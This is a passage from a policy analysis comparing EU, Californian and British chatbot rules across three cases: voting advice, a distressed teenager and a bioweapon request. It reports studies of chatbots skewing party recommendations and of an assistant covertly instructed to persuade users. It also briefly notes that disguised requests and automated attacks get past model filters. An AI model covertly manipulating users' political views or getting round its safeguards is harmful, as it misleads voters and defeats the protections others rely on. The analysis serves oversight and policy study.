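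Rules for minors also require companies to know who is a minor. Adam's Law uses a signal of the user's age bracket, which another Californian law requires operating systems to pass to apps. The signal has been called "privacy protective" because users don't have to send identity documents to each chatbot company. But it depends on the age entered for the account, so a child using a parent's tablet may look like an adult. Stricter checks identify more children, but they make adults prove their age before they can talk privately about, say, depression. Britain already requires stricter checks for pornography, and Ofcom has investigated whether Novi, a provider of companion characters, complied, according to the law firm Wiggin.

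### Early results and limits

There is little evidence yet of what these laws achieve. California's first reports will cover 2026 and arrive after July 2027. In Britain, the chair of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee told witnesses on 3 November that Ofcom had found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content, nine months after the act's child safety duties took effect. That is a short time, and the finding concerns services the act already covers, not private chatbots, but it is a reason not to assume that extending the act will quickly make chatbots safer. The need for such laws is easier to document. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that eight in ten British children use AI chatbots, compared with two thirds of adults, and that some in both groups use them for companionship.

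The main advantage of the Californian approach is that its duties do not depend on whether a distressed teenager's conversation involved a web search or took place in a "related system". The duties also apply before an app becomes popular, which matters for companion apps because even a small one can seriously harm a few heavy users.

The same focus leaves many risks unaddressed. If ChatGPT gives thousands of voters the wrong registration deadline, SB 243 and Adam's Law would not help them, and neither would the British plan unless the answer was illegal. None of these laws addresses the effect of generated summaries on newspapers or requires tests of whether a model can help someone grow a dangerous virus.

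Their definitions will also fit less well as products change. California's definition depends on capability, so it can cover new products without an amendment. A company that puts a conversational model into its kitchen speaker, for example, could lose the exclusion for speakers. But if most software gains memory and a friendly voice, a law meant for companions will apply to spreadsheets and navigation apps, and their makers will have to file reports on suicide prevention. Britain's older categories were too narrow, because they left out chatbots that did not search or share anything. The power to amend the act by regulation should let ministers respond faster next time, but with less scrutiny, because Parliament can normally only accept or reject such regulations, not amend them.

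## Three requests compared under the different rules

Suppose a Dutch voter asks ChatGPT which party to choose. A fifteen-year-old in distress talks to it for hours, during which it never searches the web. A third person asks it for help developing a biological weapon. All three use the same company's model through the same app, but different laws apply. Those laws differ in what OpenAI must have done beforehand, what evidence must exist, who can see that evidence, and what a regulator or court can change.

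### A voter who asks which party to choose

About a week before the Dutch election of 29 October 2025, the country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, warned voters not to rely on AI assistants for voting advice. Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) reports that the authority had tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's assistant on 1,500 fictitious voters, asking for the three parties that best fitted each one. The authority had built each profile from statements in two established voting guides, Kieskompas and StemWijzer, to match a particular party's positions, so it knew which party an assistant should have named.

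Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, and one did so in more than 80%. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reports about 30% for the PVV and about 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA. The Christian Democrats and three other parties hardly ever came first, even for profiles that matched their positions exactly. In its *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), the authority calls this a "vacuum cleaner effect", in which most left-wing profiles ended up with one party and most right-wing profiles with another.

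The test covered tidy lists of opinions and models from autumn 2025. It did not measure how many voters asked an assistant or followed its advice.

*Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash on the views of 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 federal election. Gemini received each person's positions on taxes, immigration and climate policy, with a rating of how important each issue was to them, and had to recommend a party. The study compared its recommendation with the party the person had voted for, and with the choice of a simple formula based on experts' ratings of the parties.

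The formula multiplies the distance between voter and party on each issue by the importance of that issue, adds the results, and recommends the party with the lowest total. Suppose a voter places herself at 8 on immigration, with an importance of 5, and at 4 on climate, with an importance of 2. Party A stands at 6 on immigration and 4 on climate, so its total is 10. Party B stands at 8 on both, so its total is 8, and the formula recommends B. Without the importance ratings, the totals would be 2 for A and 4 for B, and the formula would recommend A.

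Gemini's recommendation matched the formula's for just under 70% of voters. If everyone had followed its advice, just over half would have moved to a party closer to their views on the three issues, and about 12% to one further away. The gain was largest among people with little interest in politics or little formal education. But Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of the sample, compared with 19% for the formula, a difference of about 600 people. It recommended the left-wing party Die Linke to under 2%, compared with 5% for the formula. In most of its errors, Gemini recommended the wrong party from the correct political camp, much as in the Dutch test.

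The Dutch authority wants companies to stop their assistants from giving voting advice. But that would take help away from the people who gained most in the German study, although that gain covers only three of the issues a voter might care about.

An assistant might also change a voter's mind. In an experiment published in *Nature*, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model arguing for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* calls the effects "striking". The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI can also affect behaviour, raising the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points.

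Assistants may persuade people less in everyday use. For eight weeks, 3,160 registered voters in three American states used an assistant built for the study *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). One group's version covertly argued against their own view of universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered an opening. Another group used the normal assistant and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the open argument moved people by 21 percentage points and the eight weeks of hidden argument by 1 point, too small to distinguish from zero. The subject seldom came up, and 40% of the people in the hidden-argument group never saw it mentioned.

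A voter who asks which party to choose has raised the subject herself, so the lack of openings to bring up politics does not protect her. The 21-point figure does not apply to her, because nobody has told an ordinary assistant to persuade her. The skewed recommendations found in the Dutch and German tests are a better-documented risk for her.

### Who can correct the voting advice

The DSA clearly covers the reply only if ChatGPT searches the web to write it. In that case, from January 2027, OpenAI must have assessed how such replies affect elections.

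OpenAI must keep the documents behind its assessment for at least three years and give them to the Commission on request. Vetted researchers could ask how often people in the EU seek voting advice and which parties ChatGPT names. The Dutch authority could only approximate this with invented voters. If OpenAI's measures proved inadequate, the Commission could order it to improve them.

Any assessment should test whether OpenAI's existing safeguard works. According to Atkinson and Saproza, OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it had instructed ChatGPT to "not express political preferences or recommend candidates even when asked explicitly". The Dutch authority found that companies' measures against voting advice often failed.

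Calling ChatGPT a platform would not have protected the voter much more, because the top tier's risk assessment is the same under both labels and the other platform rules mostly concern content that users publish. But it would have made a difference in court. During the 2025 campaign, the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta over the timelines on Facebook and Instagram. In interim proceedings, a judge ruled that the timeline without profiling was too hard to find and that the apps kept switching users back to the profiled one. The judge ordered Meta to make changes within two weeks or face penalties of up to €5 million. Meta later got the deadline extended to the end of December, after the election.

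The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says that neither it nor the other Dutch regulator responsible for the DSA could have acted in that case, because Meta is based in Ireland and the services are in the top tier. The group could go to court without them, but the judge relied on Articles 25 and 27, which bind only platforms. A claimant suing a search engine would probably have to use a concrete rule, such as Article 38 on recommendations without profiling, because a judge would find it much harder to enforce a general duty to reduce risks to elections.

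The label also matters for the other assistants in the Dutch test. If the voter asks Grok's public account on X, X's designation covers the reply, which anyone can read. If she asks in Grok's own app, the Gemini app or Mistral's assistant, no top-tier duties apply, although the authority tested all four companies' assistants for the same fault.

The AI Act's model rules have little effect in this case. The code of practice's rules on harmful manipulation would cover a developer that instructed its model to favour one party, but probably not an assistant that names the AfD too often because the party is prominent in its training data.

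The Act's high-risk rules come closer, because they cover AI systems meant to influence how people vote. The Dutch authority wants AI that gives voting advice to meet the strict requirements for high-risk systems. A general assistant is not built to influence votes, and a company that tells its assistant to refuse voting advice has a good argument that the assistant is not high-risk. The requirements do not apply until December 2027.

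A specialised tool is a more likely candidate. Before the Dutch municipal elections of March 2026, local media reported that AI voting guides were making mistakes, including recommending parties that were not standing. One guide, keus.nl, ran on Anthropic's Claude, and its maker took it offline. Interior minister Heerma wrote in answer to a member of parliament's questions that no Dutch authority had the power to act against unreliable or opaque AI voting guides (Tweede Kamer, *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*, 2026). He was relying on talks with the companies and warnings to voters.

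The chatbot laws do not help the voter. California's cover distress, sexual material and emotional dependence, and the British duties cover illegal content, which does not include a poor recommendation.

### A fifteen-year-old who talks for hours

The Dutch authority wrote in its February 2026 report that vulnerable children use chatbots and companion apps relatively often and are less able to judge the risks. Suppose a 15-year-old girl tells ChatGPT every evening that she cannot cope, and ChatGPT never needs to search the web to reply.

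If she lives in the EU and never uses search, she does not count among ChatGPT's users under the DSA. OpenAI would still have to assess how these conversations affect her if the Commission treats ChatGPT as one service or the chat function as a "related system". In that case, OpenAI would need evidence about months of conversation, an auditor would examine its work, researchers could request data, and the Commission could insist on stronger age checks or parental controls. If the Commission takes the narrow view, the DSA would require none of this for conversations like hers.

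The platform rule on minors, Article 28, would help her only if she were talking to a character that another user had written and published.

Under the AI Act, OpenAI must make sure she knows that she is talking to software, which she does. A developer may decide to examine a teenager's dependency on a chatbot as a risk to public mental health, so The Next Web is too categorical when it writes that such dependency "is not a systemic risk in the AI Act's sense". Daniel Leufer of Access Now told Politico that the guidance focuses more on "so-called existential risks" than on fundamental rights. The AI Office might first learn of the girl from an incident report, which the developer would have to file only after a death or serious harm linked to the model.

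California's laws cover her whether or not the assistant counts as a search engine. SB 243's crisis protocol protects her. Once OpenAI knows her age, it must also remind her to take a break every three hours, so a conversation from 8 p.m. to midnight guarantees only one reminder, at 11 p.m. Adam's Law adds default limits, measures against flattery and independent audits.

The yearly figures on crisis referrals will not show the public how the chatbot answered her. Her family would probably have to sue to get records of how it handled such conversations. They could also ask a court to order changes if a violation had injured her.

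British law does not yet cover her private chats, and the planned duties on illegal content would apply to encouragement of suicide but not to flattery.

### Someone who wants help towards a biological weapon

Most of the duties relevant to this request come from the AI Act's model rules. Before release, OpenAI should have tested the model for this ability, added safeguards and reported the results to the AI Office. These duties apply whether the user asks through ChatGPT's search, an ordinary chat or another company's product.

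The rules do not require any particular reply. Users can get around a model's filters with disguised requests, and Lorente and Gardhouse note that researchers have automated such attacks. One successful attempt would not necessarily mean that OpenAI had broken the law. A regulator would ask whether the safeguards were adequate for what the model can do. If they were not, the AI Office could order OpenAI to strengthen them or withdraw the model. Either order would change every product that uses the model.

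Keeping the full test results secret is easier to defend here than in the voter's case, because a detailed account of where the safeguards fail would help the next person who tries to get around them. But it also means the public has to trust the AI Office and a small number of evaluators.

The DSA covers part of the same danger, for example when ChatGPT finds hazardous instructions on a web page and repeats them. Researchers could apply for data, but OpenAI would have strong security grounds to object.

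If saved conversations count as hosting, OpenAI would also have to report a suspected plan to attack people once it learned of one. The model rules have no equivalent because they concern what the model can do, not what a particular user intends. California's companion laws do not address weapons. British law could cover material found through a web search if that material amounted to a criminal offence.

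### The rules side by side

California represents the chatbot laws in this table, because Britain has not yet extended its duties to most private chats.

| | DSA search engine label | DSA platform label | AI Act model rules | Chatbot laws (California) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 45 million monthly search users in the EU | Publishing users' content; 45 million monthly users for the heaviest duties | Computing power used in training, or a Commission decision | Ability to meet a user's social needs, at any size |
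| Object regulated | The search service, and possibly the whole assistant | The platform, such as X or perhaps custom GPTs | The model, in every product | The chatbot offered to users |
| Assistant behaviour | No fixed rule; the company chooses its measures | No manipulative interfaces; a high level of safety for minors | Safeguards against dangerous capabilities | Crisis referrals; for children, breaks and measures against flattery |
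| Content | Illegal material, and lawful material that adds to a listed risk | The same, plus reports and complaints about users' content | No rule for single replies | Suicide and self-harm; sexual material for minors |
| Risk assessment | Yearly, and before critical new features | The same, in the top tier | Around release, updated when new evidence appears | Before release, under Adam's Law |
| Outside scrutiny | Yearly audit, vetted researchers, published reports | The same, in the top tier | AI Office and outside evaluators; a public summary at most | Audit findings to the attorney general; yearly data on crisis referrals |
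| Penalty | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater (SB 243) |
| Covers the voter's question? | Yes, if the assistant searches | Yes, for Grok's replies on X | Only as deliberate, large-scale manipulation | No |
| Covers the fifteen-year-old? | Disputed | Only on a platform, such as a published character | Only if the developer treats the harm as systemic | Yes |
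| Covers the weapon request? | Yes, if the assistant searches | If it takes place on a platform | Yes, through the model | No |

The differences follow largely from what each law was meant to prevent. Legislators wrote the DSA with social networks and search engines in mind, where harm comes from many people seeing or missing something. It therefore requires companies to examine broad effects on society, and it gives auditors and researchers access because company staff could not be expected to notice all of those effects. It contains little about the wording of any message, since users or website owners would write it.

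The AI Act's model rules focus on what a new model might enable someone to do. A single user with a dangerous model could cause a disaster, so the important tests take place around release and the number of users hardly matters. Those tests are poorly suited to detecting harm to a lonely teenager or a lopsided voting recommendation, which may show up only in patterns across many conversations.

### Whether the rules duplicate each other

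Critics who say that the DSA and the AI Act overlap are partly right in the weapon case. Both laws would require OpenAI to test whether ChatGPT's filters withstand disguised requests, and it could use the same results in both reports. The rest of the two assessments would differ. For the AI Office, OpenAI must estimate how much the model could help someone who got past the filters. For its DSA assessment, it would also have to look at what people in the EU ask and which web pages ChatGPT finds for them.

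The voter's case involves less duplication, though both files might mention elections. An unpersuasive model could still send 600 too many people to one party, and a test for manipulation would not detect that. A test for skewed recommendations would not detect the danger in a highly persuasive model whose recommendations are even-handed.

Neither law clearly requires anyone to study the fifteen-year-old's conversations, so the EU has almost no duplication to remove in her case. Companies would gain most from merging the two assessments where both are already strict. Merging them elsewhere would save little work, and could let a good test of weapons risks substitute for a study of everyday harm that nobody had done.

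The clearest duplication is within the DSA. If the Commission designated custom GPTs as a platform as well, OpenAI would have to provide the same kind of yearly assessment, audit and data access under both designations. A single assessment with separate chapters would make more sense than two.

### What the rules leave out

Adults in private conversations have the weakest protection. If the distressed user were forty, Adam's Law would not protect her in California, and in the EU she would be in the same uncertain position as the girl.

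Assistants outside the DSA's top tier are another gap. A voter who switches from ChatGPT to the Gemini app may get equally skewed advice from a service with fewer obligations.

An assessment that OpenAI finishes in January cannot cover what ChatGPT tells voters about a party founded in April. OpenAI would have to assess a critical new feature before launch, but that duty would not apply to an election. Commission guidelines already recommend reliable sources for election information, and the Commission could add that companies should retest answers to voting questions once parties have published their lists.

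No EU rule requires a company to measure and publish how often its assistant gives a bad answer. The Dutch authority, which has no power over OpenAI under the DSA's top tier, got its figures on voting advice by asking the questions itself.

A legal standard for a good answer would be easiest to write where people already agree. Almost everyone wants an assistant to refuse help with a biological weapon. Most people want it to steer a suicidal teenager towards help, although they may disagree about whether it should tell her parents. People disagree about which party a voter should choose, and a government that prescribed the answer would be interfering in the election. The Dutch minister wrote that the state had so far stayed out of voting guides because it must remain neutral, and that he was examining whether it should help safeguard their reliability, clarity and transparency.

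Even dedicated voting guides have no single correct result. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes research on the Swiss guide Smartvote in which small choices about the questions, the weights and the measure of similarity substantially changed the recommendations, as in the example of parties A and B. But a guide such as StemWijzer has a published method, so voters, journalists and parties can check it and object to it. With an assistant, even the company that runs it cannot see how it reaches its answers.

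Regulators could therefore set standards for how an assistant gives voting advice without deciding which party it should name. They could require it to give the same recommendation to people who state the same views, explain which issues it compared, name several parties and link to an established guide. Anyone could test from outside whether an assistant met these requirements, and a company that could not meet them would have a reason to make its assistant decline to give voting advice. The Commission could use Article 35 to recommend these standards to services in the top tier, but not to the Gemini app or a small voting guide built on someone else's model.
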